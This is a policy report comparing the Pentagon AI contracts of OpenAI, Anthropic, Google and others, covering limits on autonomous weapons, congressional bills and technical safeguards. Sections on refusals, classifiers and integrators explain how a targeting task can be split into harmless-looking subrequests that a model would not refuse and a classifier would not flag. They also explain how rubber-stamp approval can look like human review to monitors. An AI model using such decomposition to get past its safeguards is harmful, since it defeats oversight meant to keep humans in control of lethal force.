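To get the same answer in all three cases, the two sides would have to describe the forbidden conduct without referring to the law. They could write, for example:

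> The Department shall not use the AI System, or allow any contractor to use it, to select a target for attack or direct a weapon at a target, unless a human operator has first approved an attack on that individual target. Approval of an area, a period or a type of target is not enough. This restriction applies whether or not law or Department policy permits the use. Only a written amendment signed by both parties can change it.

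The unit's request now fails under the 2023 directive, the looser directive and the statute, because the officer approved a type of target, not an individual launcher. The restriction also does not need a freezing clause. The Pentagon could rewrite its directive every year and still keep this promise, since a policy that permits a use does not require it. The sovereign acts doctrine would matter mainly if Congress passed a law overriding the restriction or requiring the military to use the model this way.

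The Pentagon would have reasons to refuse. A swarm attacking 40 vehicles would need 40 approvals, and a drone that lost contact with its operator could not attack a new target. Defence against incoming missiles might leave no time for approvals, so the parties would probably need to add an exception.

Hegseth's January order rules out such a restriction in any case, and NSPM-11 may be another obstacle. In it, Trump told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of" AI systems on which the military depends. A written promise does not let the supplier switch anything off, but officials could argue that a company that can end the contract over a breach can in effect prevent use.

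The restriction also has a gap, because an operator who approved every target within a second of the model proposing it would satisfy the wording. The parties could require enough time and information for a real decision, but "enough" would be nearly as hard to define as "appropriate".

### Bills in Congress

Congress could put a limit like this into law for every supplier, but so far it has mostly asked for information. For example, when the Pentagon waives Directive 3000.09, Congress requires it to explain within 30 days why it granted the waiver, which weapon is involved and how long the waiver should last, according to a summary by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

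The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, most of the draft's language on autonomous weapons comes from a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft also takes a good deal from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write that Kelly wanted humans to keep authority over lethal force.

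The draft would put the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with its review process. NOTUS notes that it does not explain what such judgment would look like. Other parts are more concrete:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
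- The Pentagon must keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

None of this requires a person to approve each target, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would let the unit's drone hunt for launchers as long as an operator could supervise and stop it. It would probably forbid a drone that kept hunting after losing contact. If the draft were enacted, the law would require a form of human control, so the ban in OpenAI's contract would cover something specific for the first time, without an amendment to the contract. OpenAI would benefit because "law" in the clause means the law in force at the time, the reading the company rejected in March.

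The House bill, listed as H.R. 8800 in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*, would give the Pentagon more freedom. The committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would let officials decide how to resolve most of them. If this version became law, the Pentagon would still largely decide when its suppliers' bans applied. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

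Other Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin, introduced their own proposals. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, a ban the Senate committee left out of its draft. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law "the centrality of the human in making the decision about the use of force". A law requiring a person to approve each target would do this more clearly than the Senate draft.

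Someone would also have to check that the weapons complied with any such law. The Senate committee would have the Pentagon's operational testing office ensure that they work as expected in realistic conditions. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

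## How the suppliers' contract terms compare

OpenAI published the part of its Pentagon contract that deals with weapons. Information about the other suppliers' terms comes from leaks, court filings, redacted government files and Pentagon press releases. On that evidence, Anthropic's 2025 agreement had the firmest limit on autonomous weapons, and Google's 2026 deal leaves Google with the least control of any supplier. Six more companies have agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, but the public record does not show whether their contracts mention weapons.

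### The prototype agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to CDAO (2025), the companies would develop software that carries out a series of steps by itself ("agentic AI workflows") for a variety of missions.

The Pentagon committed far less than the $200 million ceiling on each of its contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI. The contract database HigherGov (2025) lists $1,999,998 for Anthropic at the time of the award, about 1% of the ceiling. It lists the same amount for OpenAI, whose award came in June, a month before the joint announcement.

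Both awards were "other transaction agreements", a flexible kind of contract that the Pentagon can use for prototypes outside most of the normal purchasing rules. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that each way of buying AI gives the government and the supplier different rights and bargaining power. An agency that buys ordinary commercial software largely starts from the seller's standard terms. In an other transaction agreement, the two sides can negotiate almost everything, so a company can propose an unusual restriction and the Pentagon can refuse it.

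In 2025 the Pentagon still accepted some of the companies' own rules. When OpenAI won its award, it said that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies (Breaking Defense, 2025). Anthropic's agreement seems to have gone further. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, reports from public and private sources that the agreement contained no lawful-use clause and explicitly prohibited both mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

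The blogger thezvi had not seen the contract, but the account fits Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic's policy for national security customers always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare. thezvi also wrote that Anthropic's engineers could monitor the military's queries, but the court, whose account is more reliable, found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

### What the four companies agreed to do

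The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has put the files online. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the agreements as involving much more than a sale of software.

All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

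Each agreement also provided for information sharing. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on how their models performed, and forecast the risks of future models. Their engineers and policy staff would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises simulating real-world crises. Google would also report on how adversaries used AI and run seminars on responsible AI.

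Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they forecast the risks of their own products. The reason given in the contracts for having the labs make these forecasts was that they have a clear view of the next wave of AI and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Even if that is true, the Pentagon still needs someone else to check the forecasts.

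All four contracts mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, thinks this casts doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later said they had set, because both had already signed contracts to build autonomous systems for the military. But an autonomous system can be an unarmed drone or a program that patches computers, and Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was in force when it signed. The phrase is better evidence that the companies knew from the start that the military was interested in autonomous systems.

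The files are least informative about limits. As the project grew, the Pentagon added new deliverables, and the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The release includes only one agreement for classified networks, OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026. It allows OpenAI's engineers to work alongside military staff at places such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. A section headed "System Oversight" is completely blacked out.

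That section might support OpenAI's claim, repeated to The Intercept, that its signed agreement bars the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, or it might equally be about cybersecurity. The Intercept found no oversight section in the files on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements, so this is weak evidence that their contracts lack one. The released text is also not completely reliable. One document asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", but in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), both the company and the Pentagon call it a draft that the government released by mistake.

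### Who signed in May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. The agreements cover eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX's agreement includes xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Early reports left out Oracle, which the Pentagon probably added later that day. MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026) listed the other seven by early afternoon in London, and Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026) has the same list. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, which quotes the Pentagon's press release, includes Oracle, as does Senator Elizabeth Warren's July letter to Hegseth (2026), which cites the release.

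All eight suppliers probably accepted a lawful-use clause. The Pentagon said every agreement was for "lawful operational use" on networks that hold secret and top-secret data. Nolan reports separately that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to terms similar to Google's "any lawful purpose". Only the Pentagon's description covers Oracle and Reflection, but Hegseth had told officials in a January memorandum to put such language into every AI contract.

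A contract with a lawful-use clause can also include other conditions, as OpenAI's added language on surveillance shows, so the eight contracts may differ in ways that can't be seen in a press release. Warren asked Hegseth whether the terms were identical, whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight something that it refused Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's wording from February was still in force. The last question matters because a new agreement could have replaced the clause that OpenAI published. She wrote that the Pentagon had ignored earlier requests from Congress and disclosed nothing about the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard.

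Michael wanted every supplier on the same terms, and OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI labs. But what is known of Google's deal suggests that its terms differ from OpenAI's. Google appears to have accepted an obligation to change its safeguards, and OpenAI says it has no such obligation.

The eight companies also supply different things. Michael called Microsoft and Amazon "infrastructure companies", because their clouds run other firms' models as well as their own. Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, an Nvidia-backed start-up that had not yet publicly released a model. Nvidia is best known for chips, and a contract for classified networks would not normally govern chips it sells elsewhere. The Intercept mentions an August 2026 New York Times report on fully autonomous drones whose software ran on Nvidia's chips.

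The Pentagon says it signed so many suppliers because it had depended too heavily on one. Michael told CNBC it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the expansion was "long overdue". She thinks staff who can compare several models will learn sooner that the models differ in accuracy and speed, but will also need training not to trust the software too much. Warren suspects another motive, citing a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic into accepting the lawful-use standard. The Pentagon could easily have had both aims, since having eight suppliers makes it less dependent on any one of them and gives it more leverage with Anthropic.

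### Google's classified deal

Google's classified agreement became public a few days before the May announcement, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that it lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the report relies on an anonymous source, although Google has not publicly disputed the quoted wording.

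The Next Web gives the fullest version of the sentence on weapons. In it, the two sides agree that Google's technology "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons (expressly including the choice of targets) that lack "appropriate human oversight and control".

OpenAI's ban applies only where another rule already requires human control. Google's sentence has no such condition, so it covers more in that respect. It also mentions target selection, so the Pentagon could not easily argue that a model on a server falls outside the sentence because the weapon it directs is a simple drone.

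The word "should" weakens Google's restriction. Bullock, the LawAI lawyer, says in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that the phrase carries no legal weight. It means such a use would be unwelcome, but the Pentagon could go ahead without breaching the contract. Lawyers normally use "shall" or "will" to impose a duty, as OpenAI's did. The phrase "not intended for" may be more useful to Google as a disclaimer. If a Google model picked the wrong target, the company could say it had never offered the product for that purpose.

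Even a binding version would have left "appropriate" undefined. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, pointed out that appropriate oversight need not involve a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. In the earlier example of the drone that hunts missile launchers, the officer's choice of valley, hour and target type could count as appropriate oversight.

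Google's agreement with the Pentagon denies the company "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google must also help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Bullock told Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

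Google describes its position in more protective terms. In a statement to Axios for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), it said it remained committed to a "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. This is close to the contract's wording and has the same weakness, because a commitment to a consensus gives Google nothing to enforce.

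Google can still limit its military work without a contract term by declining projects. The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon competition in February 2026, after an internal ethics review. Google had already advanced in the competition, which was for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice, and its official reason for leaving was a lack of "resourcing". The withdrawal kept Google's engineers from building a swarm controller, but the Pentagon can still try Gemini, Google's main AI model, for similar work under the classified deal.

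### The terms side by side

The table gives each company's latest known terms. Anthropic's date from 2025 because it never signed the agreement the Pentagon proposed to replace them.

| Company | Permitted uses | Wording on weapons | Right to veto | Control of technical safeguards | Remedy for breach | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Uses within its government policy; no lawful-use clause | No lethal autonomous warfare | None known | Anthropic built them but could not change a deployed model | Unknown | Reported; 2025 files released with redactions |
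| OpenAI | All lawful purposes; no deliberate domestic surveillance | Will not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | None published | OpenAI, by its own account | OpenAI can end the contract | Excerpt published; files released with redactions |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control | None, expressly | Google must help change them on request | Unknown | Reported; 2025 files released with redactions |
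| xAI (SpaceX) | Any lawful use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reported; 2025 files released with redactions |
| Nvidia | Lawful operational use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown beyond the Pentagon's summary |
| Microsoft | Lawful operational use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown beyond the Pentagon's summary |
| Amazon Web Services | Lawful operational use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown beyond the Pentagon's summary |
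| Oracle | Lawful operational use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown beyond the Pentagon's summary |
| Reflection | Lawful operational use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown beyond the Pentagon's summary |

### Differences that would matter in a dispute

The most important difference between Google's and OpenAI's terms is probably who controls the safeguards. If the unit hunting missile launchers asked a model to choose targets and the model refused, Google's reported terms would require the company to help change the filter at the Pentagon's request. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, so it could leave the refusal in place.

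OpenAI's position is less secure than that sounds. According to thezvi, people on both sides of the Anthropic talks believed that a company that accepts an "all lawful use" clause may not deliberately build its model to refuse lawful requests. If they were right, the Pentagon could respond to a refusal by accusing OpenAI of breaking the contract. OpenAI would reply that the contract gives it control of the safeguards, and the outcome would depend on wording it has not published. Bullock also cautioned that other parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the published assurances. Anthropic's 2025 terms would have left much less to argue about, because they forbade the use the model was refusing.

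The limits also differ in whether they depend on other rules. If the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 to require less human control, OpenAI's clause would probably cover less, unless the company is right that the contract fixed the rules at signing. Anthropic's ban would have stayed the same. The sentence in Google's contract would also be unaffected because it does not rely on the directive, though it does not bind the Pentagon anyway.

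Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, told Nolan that Google's agreement appeared "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. The gap is small on autonomous weapons, where OpenAI's clause adds almost nothing to rules the Pentagon already has to follow, but much larger on surveillance. OpenAI's contract prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, and the Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Bullock found no comparable guarantee in Google's deal.

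OpenAI is also the only company that has publicly named a remedy, which is to end the contract. But a supplier can use that remedy only if the Pentagon breaks a promise it has made, so a company with only a lawful-use clause could leave over an illegal strike but not over a lawful one it found appalling. The company would also have to know what had happened. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

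### Differences that are mostly wording

The phrases "all lawful purposes", "any lawful use", "any lawful government purpose" and "lawful operational use" give the Pentagon much the same freedom. No one has suggested that the Pentagon chose the word "operational" to limit itself, though a lawyer might argue that it excludes research or training.

Google also differs less from the other suppliers than its contract's express denial of a veto suggests. A supplier has no power over a customer's operations unless the contract grants it, and OpenAI has not published any clause that does. The denial mainly stops Google from arguing that the contract's wording on human oversight implies such a power. Anthropic says it never asked for a veto.

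"Human oversight", "human control" and "human judgment" might mean different things in a contract that defined them, but putting "appropriate" in front of any of them lets the Pentagon decide during an operation what is appropriate. In the 2026 talks, Michael proposed that the Pentagon would "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", but only "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers objected to the word because they saw it as a loophole. As thezvi points out, the Pentagon could reasonably decide that an override was inappropriate because an enemy might seize it, and the promise would then no longer apply. Late in the talks, the Pentagon was reportedly willing to drop most uses of the phrase.

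### The same request under another contract

With eight suppliers, the Pentagon can also avoid a restriction by using a different model. If OpenAI's model won't choose targets and OpenAI will not change it, a unit can try Google's. Unless a law or Pentagon policy forbids it, the military can then do whatever the loosest contract allows, provided that company's model is good enough for the job. Warren asked Hegseth how the Pentagon decides which model to use for a particular task and how it compares the models' accuracy. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls the wider US approach "regulation by contract" and considers it "profoundly inadequate". A strict contract still keeps one company's product out of a weapon, but unlike a rule that covers every supplier, it does not restrict the use of other companies' products.

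The Pentagon can also use the same model through other platforms, which have their own contracts. When CDAO announced the July 2025 awards, it said that military staff could already use many of the latest models this way, including through an Army workspace run by the company Ask Sage and through the Maven Smart System. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) treats the military's dependence on such companies as the larger worry. Taxpayers funded the Maven platform's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies.

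Toh and Mullins agree that the 2026 deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses AI models. But they argue that the Pentagon still has little ability to oversee technology it mostly rents, and they want the government to rebuild its own expertise, starting with the systems that handle battlefield data. A more immediate problem for a model supplier is that the restrictions in its own Pentagon agreement may not carry over to Palantir's. The files The Intercept obtained cover the four AI companies' agreements but not Palantir's.

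## Technical safeguards as a limit on use

OpenAI defended its Pentagon agreement by citing technical safeguards as much as the contract. When it announced the deal, OpenAI wrote that other AI labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI promised to keep its own models' safety training, screen their use with classifiers, run them only in the cloud, and have staff with security clearances work alongside the military.

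How well these safeguards work depends partly on who runs them, and on a classified network that may not be the company.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it shows the company on a classified network | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Requests that are recognisably forbidden | Nothing, unless a user complains about a refusal | The company, by retraining the model, or a customer with a full copy of it |
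| Classifiers | Requests and answers that match a forbidden pattern | Whatever records the customer lets the company's cleared staff read | Whoever runs the servers |
| Cloud-only deployment | Running the model on a drone, or retraining it without the company | Nothing by itself | The company, by handing over a copy |
| Cleared staff on site | Misuse that they notice and can talk the customer out of | What the customer shows them | The Pentagon, by ending their access |

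### Refusals and classifiers

The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A model for the military can't refuse everything that a consumer model refuses. Anthropic retrained Claude Gov to accept tasks that Claude usually refuses, such as handling classified information, according to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*. OpenAI's remark about other labs therefore has some basis. But a company can retrain a model to summarise classified documents and still refuse to choose a target for a drone.

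A ban on fully autonomous weapons is unusually hard to enforce with technical safeguards. Suppose a military unit hunting missile launchers sends a model an image of twelve vehicles and asks which is most likely to be a launcher. The model is providing decision support if an analyst checks its answer before anyone fires, but it is part of an autonomous weapon if a drone attacks the chosen vehicle straight away. The request can be identical in both cases, because the difference is in what happens after the model answers.

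Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes a source who told The Verge that classifiers "wouldn't be able to confirm whether a human reviewed" a decision to attack. They could detect indirect signs, such as hundreds of targeting requests arriving faster than anyone could read the answers. But if a unit had a person click "accept" each time without reading the answer, the traffic would look much like that of a careful human review.

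The same source said OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block a use the government considered legal. OpenAI would dispute that, since it claims full discretion over its safeguards. Google's leaked terms require the company to help change its filters on request, so a refusal may only delay the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who spent two months trying to prevent the Google deal, called its terms "shameful", according to Fortune (2026).

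### What a supplier can see

The best evidence about how much a company can see of the military's use of its model comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. The government argued that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a war. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who built Anthropic's team for national security customers, replied in a court declaration that the company has no back door or remote "kill switch". AI News (2026) quotes Ramasamy as saying that Anthropic's staff cannot "log into a DoW system to modify or disable the models during an operation". They also cannot read the prompts or other data that military users enter, and they can update the model only if both the government and its cloud provider approve.

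According to AIChief's summary, Ramasamy explained that Claude runs on an "air-gapped" system (one cut off from outside networks) managed by a contractor. Anthropic repeated this in a 96-page filing to the appeals court in Washington in April, Newsday reported. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company added that the Pentagon can test its models before deploying them.

The government did not rebut the evidence in the District Court, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in seeming powerless, since this was its defence against the charge of sabotage. Being powerless would also make it harder for Anthropic to enforce its limits on use. If the company cannot see prompts, it cannot tell whether the military is using Claude in a fully autonomous weapon. And if the government must approve every update, it can keep an older version when it dislikes the safeguards in a new one.

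OpenAI says its arrangement is different because its deployment "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. In a memo to staff before the deal, Sam Altman said OpenAI wanted to keep strengthening its monitoring as it learned from real use (Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026)). Independent verification would be an advance on Anthropic's position.

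However, OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the verification would work, including which records OpenAI's staff can read, how long those records are kept, or whether updates to the classifiers need government approval. Claude's history shows that running a model in a cloud does not by itself let its developer see anything. Trump's June memorandum may also make intervention harder, because officials could argue that a company whose classifier blocks a lawful request is preventing the use of its AI.

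### Company staff on site

OpenAI relies on staff with security clearances to address some of these problems. An engineer who works in a military headquarters can learn things that no classifier can detect, such as whether officers read the model's suggestions before acting on them. Altman wrote in his memo that researchers with clearances should be able to track how the military uses the technology and advise the government on risks.

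The contract amendment of 27 February, obtained by The Intercept, says OpenAI's engineers will help government employees set up and use the AI system. The readable text does not make them inspectors, though the redacted section on "System Oversight" may give them further duties. An engineer whose daily work is to make the product useful to a commander is also in an awkward position to report that commander.

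OpenAI writes that its staff will be "in the loop", but they have no known power to approve or stop an attack. Transformer reported that Altman told employees a few days after the deal that the company does "not get to make operational decisions". If engineers on site object to a use, they can warn the officers in charge and perhaps OpenAI's cleared managers. They can't lawfully describe a classified operation to journalists or to colleagues without clearances.

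A few engineers scattered among military commands also can't watch everything. In an August 2026 post on oversight, OpenAI wrote that traditional oversight "becomes nearly impossible" when small teams use paper-era methods to review systems that work at machine speed. OpenAI was writing about government watchdogs, but the engineers would face much the same difficulty unless they had good automated records.

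### What an integrator changes

An integrator puts another company between the supplier and the user. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic got its early lead in classified work partly through Amazon, whose cloud the intelligence agencies had arranged to use for secret material after a 2013 partnership. Claude then reached some military users inside Palantir's software, which ran on Amazon's servers. Amazon could see server activity, Palantir knew what its software was for, and the military user knew what the operation was. Anthropic relied on them for this information.

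The integrator also decides what the model is shown. Palantir could write software that divides the launcher hunt into small jobs, asking a model to describe each vehicle, then compare the descriptions with a list, then sort the results. None of these requests mentions a weapon, so the model would have no reason to refuse them, and a classifier checking them one at a time would not flag them. An integrator might do this without trying to hide anything, because such software is normally built by breaking tasks into steps. Somebody has to look at the whole system to spot the forbidden use, and the integrator is much better placed to do that than the supplier.

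The dispute over whether Anthropic had questioned Palantir about the Maduro raid shows the practical result of a supplier lacking its own record of how its model is used. A supplier with that record would have had less need to ask.

### Whether cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI's most specific technical claim is that its contract "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". The company argues that a weapon must run the model on board to make its own decisions in battle, and that OpenAI's models cannot be used this way because they stay in data centres.

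*Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, an Atlantic article that relies on an unnamed source, reports that someone suggested the same solution to Anthropic during its talks with the Pentagon. The models could analyse intelligence before an operation but would not run on the drones that made the final decisions. Anthropic rejected the idea because it thought the difference between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can now belong to networks that include data centres, and commanders will want to keep them connected to the most powerful models available.

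Directive 3000.09 supports Anthropic here. Its definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether an operator intervenes and does not mention where the computer is. A drone could send video to a data centre, where a model picks out a launcher and sends back an order to attack. If no operator intervenes, the drone and the model together have selected and engaged a target. OpenAI's own red line is against directing autonomous weapons, and a model can direct a weapon remotely.

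The best reply is that such a weapon would work badly in a real war. DroneDJ (2026) points out that drones in a swarm need a lot of processing power on board because battlefields are full of electronic interference and bandwidth is limited. An enemy who jams the connection cuts the drone off from its model. Even a good connection adds delay. If the video, the model's analysis and the reply take three seconds in total, a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has moved about 40 metres, and a drone that relied on those replies to steer would miss it.

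This is a good argument against using a remote model to steer a drone, but a weaker one against using it to choose targets. Once a remote model has picked out a truck, a small vision program on the drone can follow it. Transformer reports that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often use a cheap on-board computer for split-second judgments and do the rest of the processing in the cloud. A parked launcher won't move during a three-second delay, and if the model chooses a fixed target before launch, losing the connection afterwards makes no difference.

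Cloud-only deployment also supports OpenAI's case by removing one of the main military reasons for doing without human approval, which is that drones lose contact with their operators. A drone that has lost contact cannot use a cloud model either, and a connection good enough to carry video to a data centre could usually carry it to a person too. Speed and numbers remain a reason to do without approval. A data centre can run 40 copies of a model to watch 40 drones, while one officer would struggle to judge 40 videos at once.

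Cloud-only deployment is still useful because it stops the Pentagon from running OpenAI's model aboard a drone that seeks out targets on its own when enemy jamming cuts its connection. It also keeps the customer from retraining a copy and lets the supplier, which runs the servers, keep its other safeguards in place. But it does not justify OpenAI's stated confidence that its models could not power autonomous weapons, because a remote model could still choose targets. Preventing that would depend mostly on the other safeguards OpenAI cited, which were its safety stack, its contract, its staff, and existing law and policy. The contract and the law allow some autonomous weapons.

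### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for models that rarely refuse requests. The request appeared in P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. The government had released P00003 in the outlet's Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The document required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defined these as models built for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates".

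There were good reasons to think the document was final. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for signed contracts and no drafts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A separate document showed that OpenAI and the government had both signed an expanded P00003 on 6 February. When The Intercept asked whether the document with the refusal clause was the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed version.

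Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, then told The Intercept that the document might be a draft but that he was not sure what it was. He promised a full account of the mistake, then stopped replying. Days later the Justice Department lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

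OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'", and that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it after OpenAI objected. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said only that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His statement is consistent with Evans's, but it would also be true if an earlier signed version had contained the phrase.

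By the company's own account, the Pentagon did ask for such models, but it is less clear what it wanted from them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant fewer mistaken refusals, such as a model declining to translate an intercepted message because it describes a bomb. The Pentagon had a legitimate reason to want such refusals fixed. The document does not specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

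It is also not known what replaced the phrase. The correct P00003 had not appeared when The Intercept published its report. The contract for classified networks that OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section on "Mission Models" with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text. OpenAI could settle this by getting permission to publish that section. Until then, outsiders have to take the company's word that the models it supplies still refuse what its red lines forbid.

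### Limited roles in the drone-swarm contest

A company can also limit its part in a weapon by agreeing to supply only one component. Several AI companies set different limits of this kind when they entered the Pentagon's 2026 contest for voice-controlled drone swarms.

OpenAI joined the bids of two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. Its technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources in *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). It would not operate the swarm, connect to the weapons or have authority over targeting. Applied Intuition led one of the bids, and DroneDJ describes OpenAI's part in it as "mission control".

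Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also entered the drone swarm contest during its dispute with the Pentagon. It offered somewhat more than OpenAI. Claude would have translated spoken orders and coordinated the drones, but it would not have chosen targets or made decisions about weapons. People could have monitored the system and shut it down. Anthropic did not win, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*. Google withdrew on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal (Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026)).

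A translation role is easier to check than a promise about human judgment, because engineers can restrict its output to a fixed list of commands and keep the model disconnected from the drones' cameras. But these restrictions apply only to the model, and the swarm may still be an autonomous weapon. If a commander says "destroy any launcher in the valley", OpenAI's model could translate the order without choosing a target, and so help launch drones whose other software finds and attacks the launchers.

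The limit may also have constrained the Pentagon very little, because OpenAI's reported role matched what some defence officials already preferred. According to The Decoder, several officials told Bloomberg that they wanted generative AI only to translate commands, not to control the drones.

Such roles can grow. When OpenAI and Anduril formed a partnership in December 2024, they described defence against drones as its "initial focus" (Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024)). Fourteen months later, OpenAI was helping to build controls for a drone swarm.

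## What the government can do to a company that refuses

The Pentagon can refuse to buy from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, as a private customer can, but it can also shut that supplier out of other companies' military work. It has also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. Two courts have issued conflicting rulings on how far the Pentagon may go, and the exclusion still in force rests on the law that would be easier to use against another supplier.

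### From buying elsewhere to compelling supply

The government's mildest response to a refusal is to choose another company. Judge Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch.

Ending an existing contract costs the supplier more but is still an ordinary commercial step. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the government could have terminated Anthropic's contract or reopened the competition for the work. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, contrasts what the Pentagon did with winding down the relationship through normal purchasing channels. However, ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from the products that Palantir and other contractors sold to the military.

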